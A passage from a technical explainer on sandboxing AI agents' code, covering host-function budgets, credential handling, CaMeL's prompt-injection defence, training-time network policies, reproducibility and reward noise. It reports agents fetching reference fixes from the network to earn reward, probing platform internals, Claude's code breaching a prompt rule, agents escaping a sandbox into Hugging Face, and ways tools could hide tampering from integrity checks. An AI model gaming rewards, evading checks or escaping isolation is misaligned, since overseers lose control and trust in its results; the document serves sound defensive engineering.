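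Zarov and colleagues now check the source code and the build before running anything. Rust programs can't use `unsafe` features, which could hide a direct request to the kernel, and the finished program can't contain the usual functions for starting another process. The build runs offline and may use only approved libraries. They also removed every copy of Python from the sandbox.

Zarov and colleagues also ruled out grading the agents' programs on the task's server, because it holds the reference answers, has network access and serves every rollout.

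A third idea was to verify the checking tools by hashing each one. This is circular, because a tool in the same sandbox would have to calculate the hash. Uploading a clean tool doesn't help either, since the agent controls the shell that runs it.

The last rejected design would have refused to grade a program whenever the jail failed. An agent could then break the jail on purpose, and its rollout would end in an error instead of a low score. The grader now continues grading and records the failure, so developers can at least see it.

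The integrity check can miss changes because the server, which makes the comparison, gets the list of files by running ordinary tools inside the sandbox. If an agent replaced one of these tools, the check would normally detect it, because the list includes the tools' own directories. If the agent replaced several in a coordinated way, they could hide one another's changes. Zarov and colleagues haven't seen this happen, and they could search for it afterwards because they log every command outside the sandbox. Where the platform allows it, having the host read the sandbox's files directly would be safer, because the check wouldn't rely on tools the agent could replace.

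## What may the code call outside the sandbox?

Code that can only read a table and write a file can't look up a postcode, ask another model a question or install a missing package. For such jobs, the developer has to let it call a host function or a network service outside the sandbox. The sandbox's limits don't apply to that function or service, so the developer has to limit it separately.

### From the stub to the answer

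For the forty orders that have no region, the shop's code can call `region_of(postcode)`. Inside the sandbox, `region_of` is only a stub, a function with the right name but no lookup table behind it. The stub packs the postcode into a message, sends it to the host and waits. The host then runs something like this:

```python
def handle_region_of(postcode):
    if not (isinstance(postcode, str) and POSTCODE.fullmatch(postcode)):
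        raise ValueError("not a postcode")
    if budget.left < 1:
        raise RuntimeError("no lookups left")
    budget.left -= 1
    try:
        return find_region(postcode)
    except Exception:
        budget.left += 1
        raise
```

The host first checks that the argument is text in the form of a postcode. This check has to run on the host because code in the sandbox may be able to replace the stub and send any message. The host then checks the budget, subtracts one lookup and looks up the region. If the lookup fails, the host restores the budget and returns an error, which the stub raises like any other Python error. If it succeeds, the host sends back only the region's name, even if its table also lists every customer at that postcode. Monty suspends the program at such a call instead of using a stub, but the host does the same work.

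### Budgets in Kundu's experiments

Kundu's study of neural-network weights relies on functions like this. In one experiment, Claude writes the weights of a network that plays Go on a small board. To see the network play, Claude's code calls a stub named `play_games`. The parent process checks the budget, plays 128 games with the weights the code last saved, and returns win rates, some tactical statistics and up to eight game records. The budget is 0, 10, 25 or 50 batches, depending on the run. If a call raises an error, for example because of a misspelled argument, the parent returns the batch to the budget.

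A function's return value can determine what an experiment tests. When Claude had to identify which of two models had been trained to flatter its users, a function named `attention` showed which words each part of a model drew on. It never returned the models' text, because a few flattering answers would have revealed which model it was.

Kundu's first way of counting passes failed in the last experiment, where Claude edits a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to improve its mathematics. A function named `practice` runs the original and edited models on problems that Claude chooses. At first each call used one pass, however many problems it included, so Claude asked for 512 at a time. Each call took about an hour, and a run with 50 passes would have exceeded the computing cluster's 48-hour limit. Kundu abandoned that run and began counting one pass for every 64 problems, rounded up, so that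 512 problems used eight. If a request exceeds the remaining budget, the host refuses it before doing any work and deducts no passes.

The shop would make the same mistake if it let the code look up a whole list of postcodes in one call but limited only the number of calls. If the host doesn't count failed calls towards the limit, it should also cap the number of failures when the code may be hostile. Otherwise, a program could indefinitely repeat a call that uses an hour of machine time before failing.

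A lost connection is harder to handle, because the host may have finished the work without the answer getting through. Kundu's software gave each practice call an identifier and used it to collect the result after an interruption, so no call was lost or charged for twice. Avoiding duplicates matters even more when a function changes something. If the shop's agent can issue refunds, a repeated request must not pay the customer again.

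A budget on calls to a function works only if the code can't do the function's job itself. Claude's sandbox contained NumPy and the Go network's weights, which are enough to run the network without calling `play_games`. Only the prompt forbade this, so Kundu had to check Claude's code afterwards, and found no violations in the Go runs. In a similar experiment with a network that plays the video game Breakout, Claude's code calculated part of the first layer's response to two invented inputs. Kundu's automatic search for suspicious code missed this breach, but Claude admitted it one turn later.

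### Live objects instead of messages

Anything that passes between a stub and the host has to be converted to bytes and back, which can be slow for large data. In one of the Qwen runs, Claude's code tried three times to save an edited table of about 1 GB and reached the 300-second limit each time, because Kundu's software read the data inefficiently. Claude found another edit, which changed 18.5 million weights. After Kundu fixed the fault, Claude's final edits in the other two runs changed fewer than 10,000 weights, so the fault had influenced Claude's solution as well as its speed. Even with the fix, saving 1 GB took 104 seconds.

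*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that avoids this copying. An agent is an ordinary Python object, and its methods are the model's tools. The model's code runs in the agent's process and works directly on the agent's objects. If the shop passed its orders to such an agent as a list, the prompt would contain the variable's name, its type, its true length and a few entries from each end. The code could loop over the whole list and pass a large result to another method without copying it.

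Using live objects seems to save tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the framework's agent solved 82.2% with GPT-5.5 and used about 1.1 million tokens per task. PI, a minimal coding agent, solved 78.2% and used 2.2 million. Furgale and colleagues attribute the saving partly to live objects. But the agents differ in other ways, and OpenCode, which doesn't have live objects, solved 78.6% with only 1.3 million tokens per task.

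The disadvantage is that nothing separates the code from the objects it uses. Furgale and colleagues describe a customer-support agent whose `is_refund_eligible` method checks that an order arrived no more than 30 days ago. The model's code has the same `order` object. Unless the developer makes that object read-only, the code can change the number of days, and the method will approve the refund. This could happen by mistake or because a customer asked for it in a message. With a stub, the code would send only an order number, and the host would look up the date in its own records.

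Furgale and colleagues acknowledge that their code check, which rejects calls such as `eval` and `exec`, protects the agent's loop but not the host. They recommend putting the whole agent in a sandbox, and they note that designs which sandbox only the code have to give it copies rather than live objects. A sandbox around the agent protects the rest of the machine, but it puts the agent's own database connections and passwords inside with the model's code. Live objects therefore suit an agent like SPEAR, which has trusted data and large tables. Once the shop's table includes customer notes, stubs and copies are the better choice, despite the slower transfer.

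### A permitted function has the host's permissions

A host function runs with the host's permissions on arguments chosen by the sandboxed code. It can therefore become what security researchers call a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions can cause to misuse its own permissions. Stronger isolation doesn't prevent this misuse, because the developer has deliberately allowed the call.

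If `region_of` inserted the postcode directly into a database command, an argument containing a command instead of a postcode could run under the host's database account. The check in the code above would reject such an argument. The host should also pass the postcode to the database as a separate value, which the database never interprets as a command.

Amazon had to fix this kind of mistake twice in Bedrock AgentCore, its hosted service for agents. The service runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. Its software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to control the service, includes a helper, `install_packages`, which builds the command that installs Python packages in the sandbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company BeyondTrust found that a specially written package name could make the helper run other commands.

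The fault was in the helper that prepared the command, which relied on an incomplete denylist of characters. In version 1.6.1, Amazon replaced the list with a stricter rule for valid names, but BeyondTrust found that the new rule still accepted a form of name that could carry a command. Amazon fixed that flaw in version 1.18.1. BeyondTrust reported that the Firecracker isolation held.

The commands were dangerous even inside the sandbox because developers can attach an execution role to it, which gives the code permission to use other Amazon services. BeyondTrust read the role's temporary credentials. An attacker with those credentials could do whatever the role allowed, and the activity might look like the application's own in Amazon's logs.

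An attacker needed an affected SDK version, a sandbox with an execution role, and some influence over the package name. The name could come from a user, a document the agent had read, or a list of dependencies in someone else's code. Amazon now advises developers not to give the helper any package name written by a model. This makes the helper much less useful to agents, which often discover they need a package while writing code. A developer could instead keep an allowlist of complete package names, so the host doesn't need rules for which characters are safe.

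### Keeping credentials out

The shop's order program doesn't need an execution role, because it needs no access to Amazon's services. BeyondTrust recommends leaving the role out in such cases and giving it narrow permissions otherwise.

When a task needs a credential, a host function can use it on the code's behalf. For example, when SPEAR's code calls `llm()`, the host can add the key for the model being called without passing it to the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox can also add a password to a web request after the request leaves the sandbox. The code can use the service, but it can't print the credential, save it for a later rollout or send it to someone else.

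Developers also have to remove the credentials that a process inherits. Kundu's sandbox deletes every environment variable whose name begins with `ANTHROPIC_`, but this would miss a key stored under another name. GlucoAgent clears all the variables and restores only those on a fixed list, which is safer. During Avalon-M1's training, Zarov and colleagues saw agents probing the platform itself in 25 environments, where environment variables revealed the names of internal services. They found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

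Keeping a key outside the sandbox stops the code from stealing it, but the code may still be able to misuse it. If the shop's key can both read and cancel orders, and a host function forwards any request, the code can cancel orders through that function. The function should accept only the requests it was written for, and the key should permit only those requests.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

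A host function can check that an email address is well formed, but this doesn't establish whether the code should send email to it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that allows or blocks the email based on where the address came from.

Suppose an employee of the shop tells the agent to read the delivery note on order 1041 and confirm the requested date to the customer by email. In CaMeL, a model that sees only this request writes the program:

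```python
note = get_note(1041)
date = ask_reader("Which date does the customer want?", note)
address = get_email(1041)
send_email(address, f"We will deliver on {date}.")
```

`ask_reader` gives the note to another model, which can extract a date from it but cannot call any tools. The model that writes the program never receives the note, so instructions planted in it can't add a line to the program.

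A planted note can still affect the values the program uses. If the program also took the address from the note, an attacker could put their own address there. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own Python interpreter, which labels each value with its source and who may read it. The label on `date` shows that it came from the note, and the message inherits that label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against that tool's policy. The policy for `send_email` might allow an address from the shop's database but require the employee's approval for one taken from a note.

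Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, messaging, travel and banking tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. That seems a small loss for protection that doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack.

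The guarantee depends on how good the policies are, however, and someone has to write one for every tool. If the policies are too strict, the employee gets so many approval requests that they may stop reading them. CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the data are true. A planted note can still make the reading model return the wrong date, and the email will then confirm that date to the right customer.

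Information can also leak without appearing in an argument. If the number of calls to an outside service depends on a private value, whoever runs the service can infer something about that value by counting the calls. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also tracks the conditions and loops that determine whether a call happens, but this leads to more refusals. Requests such as "do whatever the customer's note says" remain a problem in either mode, because the model has to write the program before the note is read.

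### Network access during training

The safest network rule is to block all access, as GlucoAgent does. The shop can do the same and provide occasional lookups through a host function. Zarov and colleagues also turned off network access where they could, but many of their software tasks need it to copy a project or install its packages.

Agents used network access to find answers. Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the version history of the OpenSWE tasks, then audited 66 rollouts. In 24 of them, the agent had fetched the project or the fix itself from GitHub. Those 24 rollouts had an average score of 0.58, while the other 42 averaged 0.05. The 24 rollouts earned about 87% of the total reward, so training on the sample would mainly have reinforced downloading. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from rollouts that had fetched something from the network.

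Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a much lower rate for *LEGO-RL*, a training system for coding agents from Huawei. Agents downloaded the reference fix in 1.9% of cases before the researchers added defences. But the agents could also read the projects' version history then, and did so in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases, so many of those looking for the fix may not have needed the network. The low download rate therefore doesn't show that an open network is safe once the history is clean.

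### Rules by host, path and method

Zarov and colleagues replaced the choice between an open and a closed network with a policy for each sandbox. A policy is an ordered list of rules about the host (here, the server's name), the path on that server and the method, which distinguishes fetching data from sending it. For a repair task in the programming language Go, the policy might look like this:

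```text
deny    any method   Go package registry: this project and its copies
allow   fetch        Go package registry: everything else
allow   fetch        Python package registry
deny    any method   everything else
```

The order matters because the Go registry can supply any later version of a public project, including the one with the fix, and copies under other owners' names may contain it too. If the general permission came first, the agent could get the answer from a server the policy allows. For similar reasons, Zarov and colleagues' machine-learning tasks permit Python packages and trained models from Hugging Face, but not its datasets.

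Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple firewall can't read which path a program requests. Zarov and colleagues send the traffic through a proxy that checks each request inside the encrypted connection. When the proxy blocks a request, it immediately returns an error with the reason, so the agent's tools don't keep waiting for a reply. The proxy can also record the requests it would block without blocking them, which helps developers find the packages a task needs before they enforce a policy.

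The environment can use a looser policy while it sets up the task, then tighten it before the agent's first command. The switch is complete only when the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old one. Otherwise, a program started during setup could leave the agent a connection that the new policy forbids.

Agents with administrator rights could turn off a firewall inside the sandbox, so Zarov and colleagues enforce the rules in the proxy and the platform's network settings, both outside the agent's reach. Du and colleagues use a separate helper container with higher privileges, which the agent cannot modify, and change the rules for each phase of the task.

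Du and colleagues also preinstalled the packages needed for grading in the sandbox's image. This raised the median grading time in their test from 2.72 to 3.81 seconds, but they kept it because the tests no longer depend on whatever an outside server supplies.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which makes smolagents and hosts models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but their sandbox let them use a package service, and they escaped through it.

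In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. Zarov and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to study how training pressure changes groups of agents.

A package service is much like a host function. It runs outside the sandbox, usually has its own network access, and acts on requests the code chooses. A network allowlist that lists only this service is therefore no safer than the service's software. If the developer knows which packages a task needs, it's better to install them before the rollout and leave the service out. If agents have to choose packages as they work, the service should run on an isolated machine that holds no credentials for anything else and can connect only to the registries it copies from.

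## How is the same code made to give the same result?

A package service that copies from a live registry may install one version of pandas today and another next month. If the new version treats missing dates differently, the shop's five lines of code could print different medians for the same 1,000 orders. Such differences make an agent's work hard to check, and in training they can cause a correct answer to receive the wrong reward.

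Developers reduce the problem by giving the agent deterministic utilities, whose output depends only on their input. Examples include functions that parse the text "3 June 2026" into a date or find the median of a list of numbers. Date arithmetic is also deterministic if the caller supplies every date, as in `days_late(promised, today)`, but not if the function reads the computer's clock.

Search can be deterministic too, if the index stays fixed. *FutureSim* (2026) is a test that replays past events while agents forecast what comes next. The agents search a stored collection of news articles, and the search tool returns nothing published after the simulated date. The same search on the same simulated day should therefore return the same articles a year from now, whereas the results of a live web search can change.

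### Reruns, other machines and replays

A developer who runs a program twice on one machine usually wants the same result both times. This is the easiest case, because the processor and libraries haven't changed. Getting the same result on a colleague's machine requires the same library versions, and sometimes the same order of arithmetic.

An exact replay covers a whole rollout, including every program the model wrote and every answer a host function returned. A replay has to use recordings, because the model would probably write different programs if the developer started the rollout again.

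### What varies inside Python

| Source of variation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | `orders.sample(100)` picks a different hundred orders each time | Supply a fixed seed, as in `orders.sample(100, random_state=7)` |
| The clock | The delay of an order that hasn't arrived grows every day | Let the host supply `today` as a variable |
| Order of a set of strings | `list(set(orders["region"]))[:3]` may pick different regions in a new process | Sort the set first |
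| Order of a directory listing | `os.listdir("/input")` may return the files in another order on another machine | Sort the names |
| Library versions | A new pandas release changes a default | Install exact versions in one image and use that image everywhere |
| Parallel arithmetic | An average differs in its last digit | Use one thread, or compare results with a small tolerance |

The order of strings in a Python set stays the same within one process but can change in the next. Python arranges the strings according to a number calculated from each one, and it mixes a new random value into that calculation whenever a process starts. The random value stops attackers from preparing strings that would slow a program down.

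A developer can fix the random value by setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED`. But Lehmann starts each program in Python's isolated mode, which ignores that variable, so those programs have to sort their sets to get a consistent order. The shop's five lines give the same result either way, because pandas sorts the regions by name when it groups them.

Even with the same seed, a random sample can differ between two machines with different NumPy versions, because NumPy's developers may change the numbers that its newer generator produces for a given seed.

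Parallel arithmetic causes trouble because computers round after every addition:

```python
print((0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3)   # 0.6000000000000001
print(0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3))   # 0.6
```

Most decimal fractions have no exact binary form, so the rounding in a sum depends on which pair of numbers Python adds first. When eight cores each add up part of a column, the way the library divides the column or combines the partial sums can change the last digit of the total. That rarely matters for a printed median, but if the next line tests whether an average is greater than 0.6, the program may take a different branch.

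Lehmann and Sun and colleagues, in GlucoAgent, both restrict the numerical libraries to one thread. For a short list, Python's `math.fsum` avoids the problem by tracking the lost digits, and returns 0.6 for these three numbers in any order.

Agents often overlook such details in their own code. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of tests that agents wrote for open-source projects, names careless file handling and non-deterministic functions as a major cause of flaky tests. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next, although the code it tests hasn't changed.

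### Why a limit in seconds gives different results

Suppose a program for the shop takes 7 seconds on an otherwise idle machine and the sandbox allows 8. If other rollouts on the machine make the program take a fifth longer, it runs for 8.4 seconds and fails. Raising the limit, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did for their slower models, makes such failures rarer, but a busy enough machine can still cause them.

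In Wang and colleagues' DrugClaw, a timeout can also change the answer, because the agent then falls back on the database's standard query. The same question can therefore produce different evidence on a fast machine and a slow one.

Processor time is steadier because it doesn't include time spent waiting for a free core. Lehmann allows a game-playing program 600 seconds of processor time per game. But the program still gets more done in those 600 seconds on a faster processor, and each step has a separate limit of 10 seconds.

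The host can limit how many steps a program executes instead of how long it runs. The interpreter adds one to a counter for each operation and stops the program when the count reaches a limit, such as ten million. If everything else is deterministic, a program with an endless loop then stops at the same point on a laptop and on a server.

Counting the steps a program runs is easy in an evaluator like the one in smolagents, which carries out each node of the syntax tree itself. Some WebAssembly runtimes can also count instructions. In standard Python, a developer can count lines with the interpreter's tracing hook, but the hook slows every line.

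Step counts don't measure the work done inside compiled code. One line can use pandas to sort a billion numbers, and an evaluator would count the call as a single operation. The host therefore still needs a time limit, which should be long enough that ordinary delays never reach it. The host should also record a timeout separately from an exceeded step count. Pydantic's documentation for Monty shows a limit of 20 milliseconds stopping an endless loop, so the number of times that loop runs can vary from machine to machine.

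The same problem arises with the deadline for a whole rollout, which for Avalon-M1's teams was 2 hours at the start of training and just over 5 by the end. Elapsed time on a shared cluster depends on queues and other jobs, so Zarov and colleagues instead calculate how long the team's steps would take on a fixed reference system, taking into account which steps had to wait for others. An identical sequence of steps therefore uses the same amount of the deadline however busy the cluster is.

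### Recording and replaying a rollout

To replay one of the shop's rollouts, the developer needs the model's programs in order, the original files, the seed, the supplied date and the sandbox image. The host also has to record each result that it sends into the sandbox:

```text
program 3, call 1:  region_of("SW1A 1AA")  ->  "London"
program 3, call 2:  region_of("ZZ99 9ZZ")  ->  error: unknown postcode
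```

During the replay, the host returns the recorded region for the first call and raises the recorded error for the second, without looking anything up. If the program passes a postcode that doesn't match the log, something has changed, and the host should stop. Otherwise it would return results recorded for a different postcode. Recordings also let a developer replay a rollout that issued a refund without paying the customer again.

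Monty suits this method because it pauses at each host-function call until it receives a result, and that result can come from a log as easily as from a real lookup.

Monty can also save the state of a session between programs. Its `dump` function turns the state into bytes, which another process or machine can load to continue the session. If the seventh program in a session fails, a developer who saved the state after the sixth can start from there. Monty checks a version marker when it loads the bytes, so the developer should keep the version of Monty that saved them. The bytes don't include anything outside the interpreter, such as the shop's database.

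Agent software often shortens or rewrites the conversation between steps, so the final transcript may differ from what the model received and wrote. Du and colleagues therefore record the exact tokens at the server that runs the model. They need these tokens for training, which adjusts the probability of each token the model produced.

### One slow machine in a training run

Suppose eight rollouts all calculate the shop's medians correctly, so each should get a reward of 1. But one runs on a busy machine, so its last program times out and the grader records 0.

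Many training systems normalize the rewards within such a group. They subtract the average, as in the earlier example of a copied answer, and then divide by the standard deviation. Du and colleagues use this form, with a tiny constant added to the divisor to prevent division by zero:

```text
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

The average here is 7/8, or 0.875, and the standard deviation is about 0.331.

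| Rollout | Recorded reward | Advantage | Advantage without the timeout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The one that timed out | 0 | −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65 | 0 |
| Each of the other seven | 1 | 0.125 / 0.331 = +0.38 | 0 |

With eight correct scores, the group would have taught the model nothing, which is reasonable, since it had already mastered the task. The false zero instead makes the model less likely to repeat what it wrote in a correct rollout. Zarov and colleagues note that the lowest possible advantage in a group of K rollouts is −√(K−1). For eight rollouts this is −2.65, which is the advantage the correct rollout received.

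*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, warns that false negatives, where a correct solution fails the tests, penalize correct behaviour. The damage is greatest on tasks the model almost always solves. If all eight rollouts are correct but one times out, that rollout's advantage falls from 0 to −2.65. If only four are correct and one of them times out, its advantage falls less, from +1 to −0.77.

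The way tasks are chosen can make a false zero more harmful. Zarov and colleagues drop groups in which every reward is equal, and they return more often to tasks whose last groups had large advantages. A single false zero could therefore keep a group that they would otherwise have dropped and make its task more likely to be chosen again. A group that fails to complete doesn't cause this problem, because they leave its task's priority unchanged.

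Zarov and colleagues found that false zeros "correlate with behaviour", and warn that this biases what the model learns, whereas random false zeros would mostly add noise. For example, the longest rollouts are the most likely to time out on a busy machine. These may be the ones in which the model checks its results, so it could learn to skip the check.

Their audits give some idea of how common the underlying faults are. Of the 147 environments' repositories, 49 needed fixes for failures that killed a session, such as when a server stalled or the sandbox ran out of memory. Thirty-four needed fixes for wrong grading or broken tasks, and 11 for failures of a model acting as grader. In 24, several agents could interfere with one another by using the same files, counters or graders at once. Some repositories had more than one kind of fault. These counts don't measure how many rollouts got a wrong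 reward.

### How often is the sandbox to blame?

These faults can look like a problem with the training method. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's developers at first blamed their learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it before they found that a significant portion of the training failures came from the environment. Some sandboxes started so slowly that they timed out. In the worst cases, one mismatch at the boundary between the sandbox and the surrounding software left the model with empty output for about 40 steps and corrupted the reward for the whole rollout.

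In one analysis from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software tasks, 141 of 746 failed attempts (19%) had crashed before the agent did anything. The researchers excluded those attempts when they studied the agents' mistakes, but an automatic scorer that recorded only success or failure would have counted them against the agents.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of resource limits. One Claude model attempted the same command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. In the strictest setting, each container had exactly the recommended resources and was killed as soon as it exceeded them. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks in that setting and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than in the strictest setting.

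Only part of that difference came from repairing false failures. When the ceiling rose to three times the recommendation, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that ceiling, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agents could now use methods that needed more resources, which in effect made the test easier.

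Grading itself seems more stable. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers repeated 1,929 of a self-improving coding agent's test evaluations, using its finished patches (changes to a project's code). They ran each evaluation three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core. In 23 cases, all six results differed from the agent's archived result, and 7 of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the container images changed the majority result in 16 cases, or 0.83%. None of these differences changed which version of the agent performed best.

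Ding and colleagues held the patches fixed, using archived evaluations from SWE-bench Verified. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 rollouts on the same benchmark, with the agents writing new patches each time. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Most of the variation on this benchmark therefore seems to arise while the agent works, and little of it in the final tests. The sandbox could still cause some of it, since a slow or failed command during the work can change what the agent does next.

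### Retry, leave out or score zero

When a sandbox fails, the host can try again. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, checks its sandbox server every 30 seconds and restarts it if necessary. After a failed execution, the host waits 60 seconds and retries up to five times.

If the sandbox still doesn't respond, *Code-A1* assigns a reward of zero, on the grounds that every sample in the group then gets the same reward, so the advantage is zero. This works if the failure affects the whole group, but if it affects one sample out of eight and the others are correct, that sample gets an advantage of −2.65, as in the example above.

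Du and colleagues instead give a rollout no weight in training if its execution failed. In the example, the remaining seven rollouts would all have a reward of 1, so the model would correctly learn nothing from them. The host has to remove the failed rollout before it calculates the average; otherwise, the other seven keep their +0.38.

Excluding every timeout would also be a mistake, because an agent could then avoid a low score by hanging on purpose. Du and colleagues keep rollouts in which the execution worked but the agent didn't finish. Rollouts in which a program exceeds a step limit should be kept too, because the step count doesn't depend on the machine's speed.

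Preventing the failures is better still. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing a container a certain amount of memory and setting the limit at which the system kills it higher, so that a brief spike doesn't kill it. The gap is right when scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. Terminal-Bench followed this approach for version 4.0, running its tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

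### Calls to a model, and answers that are reliably wrong

The Python sandbox can't make a helper that calls a language model deterministic. SPEAR's `llm()` uses a default temperature of 0.2, which allows some randomness. Setting it to zero would help only partly, since the judge Lu and colleagues used gave varying answers even at zero.

The order of additions is probably part of the reason here too. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the processors split up the arithmetic. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a difference in a late digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

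The host can record a model's reply and use it in a replay, but that only repeats one of the answers the model might have given. To learn how much a score varies, a developer has to run the model several times.

SPEAR had a similar false zero. Its evaluation counted a row as wrong if the judge took too long over it. In tests with other models, 5 to 30% of the rows sometimes hit the provider's request limit, so Lu and colleagues added a slower second pass to recover them.

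Developers can also reduce the number of decisions left to the model. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which an expert's program fixes the order of the steps and calls the model only for limited jobs, such as interpreting an error log. This makes the agent's path much more predictable, but most of its plans still failed on a travel-planning benchmark. It met all the requirements in 35.56% of cases, compared with 18.00% for the best earlier system with the same model.

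Keeping library versions fixed can make the same error recur on every run. Ding and colleagues examined software tasks in the language Go, where the grader has no network access and its stored packages match those used by the reference solution. A correct patch that needs another version of a package can't build there. They chose tasks with this risk and tested 15 patches that the benchmark had accepted. Six failed all three runs with the stored packages, then passed all three once the researchers added the packages those patches needed.

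The problem may be rare elsewhere. The standard offline setting of the same benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, rejected none of the 59 accepted patches that it could have affected, though a sample that small can't rule out a rejection rate of nearly 5%. Rerunning the six rejected patches would have given the same wrong verdict every time.

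## What do the restrictions cost the agent?

Those six correct patches failed because the sandbox withheld a package they needed, so restrictions can also break legitimate code. The harm depends on what the developer takes away. Blocking the network doesn't affect the shop's median program, but an agent that couldn't group rows or write a loop could do little with a table of 1,000 orders.

### SPEAR without Python

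Lu and colleagues tested what SPEAR, LinkedIn's agent for improving judges' prompts, loses when it can't write programs. They scored most of the judges with Cohen's kappa, which is calculated like this:

```text
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Subtracting chance agreement matters when most examples have the same label, as 78% do for the judge that checks job locations. A judge that always chose that label would agree with the humans 78% of the time. But chance agreement would also be 78%, so its kappa would be 0.

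The table shows the final kappa for the location judge and for the judge that sorts another agent's tool use into five classes.

| Version of SPEAR | Job location | Tool use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting prompt, before any rewriting | 0.035 | 0.202 |
| Full agent | 0.407 | 1.000 |
| No Python | 0.059 | 0.206 |
| No Python, but the whole training table in the agent's prompt | 0.311 | 0.222 |
| Two ready-made functions instead of Python | 0.276 | 0.226 |
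| Same tools, used in a fixed order | 0.140 | 0.684 |
| Same tools, with GPT-4o instead of GPT-5.4 | 0.024 | 0.220 |

Removing Python lowered kappa by 0.35 on job location and by 0.79 on tool use, where the agent's final kappa was almost the same as its starting kappa.

Pasting the training table into the prompt closed 72% of the gap on job location but only 2% on tool use. Many of the job location mistakes involved phrases such as "within commutable distance", and a model can notice a repeated phrase by reading. For tool use, the agent had to find out which classes the judge confused, which meant sorting about 75 rows into a five-by-five grid and counting the rows in each cell.

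The two ready-made functions produced that grid and calculated scores for groups of rows. Lu and colleagues say providing them recovered performance on neither task. That is clearly true of tool use, but on job location the functions recovered 62% of the gap, by the same calculation as for the pasted table, so "neither" seems too strong.

The tool-use result also fits poorly with one of Lu and colleagues' conclusions, that Python's irreplaceable contribution is counting the confused classes. The ready-made function did that counting, but the agent gained almost nothing from it. In SPEAR's best run, the agent also read examples of each confused pair and chose its next analysis after seeing the new results. Their other explanation, that the agent has to write its own analysis as it goes, fits this better. Python may also matter because SPEAR uses it to save notes and call `llm()`, so an agent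 without Python presumably lost its notes and its drafting helper.

Python isn't enough on its own. GPT-4o with all the tools did no better than GPT-5.4 without Python. Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the same four tools with a generic prompt and none of SPEAR's safeguards. This agent averaged 0.183 on job location over three runs, compared with 0.444 for SPEAR.

### How reliable are these numbers?

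Most of the versions in the table ran only once, on 130 validation rows for job location and 50 for tool use. The 95% confidence intervals for job location overlap slightly, at 0.20 to 0.58 with Python and −0.11 to 0.23 without, although Lu and colleagues describe the intervals with and without Python as separate. The intervals also omit the large variation between runs. The full agent scored 0.254 on job location in another single run and averaged 0.483 over seven, so removing Python could plausibly lower the score by 0.2 or by 0.4.

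The evidence for a loss on tool use is much stronger, because even the worst of five full runs reached 0.86. The cause of the loss is less certain, because the version without Python also had a different system prompt.

On the other three tasks in the comparison, removing Python lowered scores by only 0.05 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of them, a test of causal reasoning, scores were slightly lower with the table pasted in than with neither the table nor Python.

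### What code can reach and what it can express

The full version of SPEAR got its perfect score with no network access and a read-only table. These rules limit what the code can access, whereas removing Python or replacing it with two fixed functions limits which analyses the agent can write. The ablations suggest that a developer can restrict access severely if the agent can still write any analysis of the data it has. They don't show how restricting access affects performance, because Lu and colleagues didn't compare the sandbox with unrestricted Python.

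Lehmann measured the effects of limits on expression in more detail, using programs that models wrote to play unfamiliar games. When the four strongest models could use ordinary Python and got feedback on earlier attempts, their programs solved 99% of episodes on levels the models hadn't seen.

Lehmann then limited the models to NumPy programs with loops of fixed length, no nested loops, and no branches that depended on the data. These programs still solved 91%, a loss of 8 percentage points with a confidence interval of 4 to 12. The models could use array operations instead. For example, NumPy's `where` picks between two values for each element of an array, so it can replace many `if` statements.

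Restricting the method lowered the solve rate far more. With only one attempt, the models' unrestricted programs solved about 93%, but their programs solved 40% when Lehmann told the models not to simulate the game or search through possible moves. The restricted programs also had to choose each move within 50 milliseconds, which may explain part of the drop.

For the shop, this suggests that banning `while` would barely limit the agent, because a `for` loop can usually do the same job, but that banning every way of going through the orders would limit it more.

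### A workspace stripped of computation

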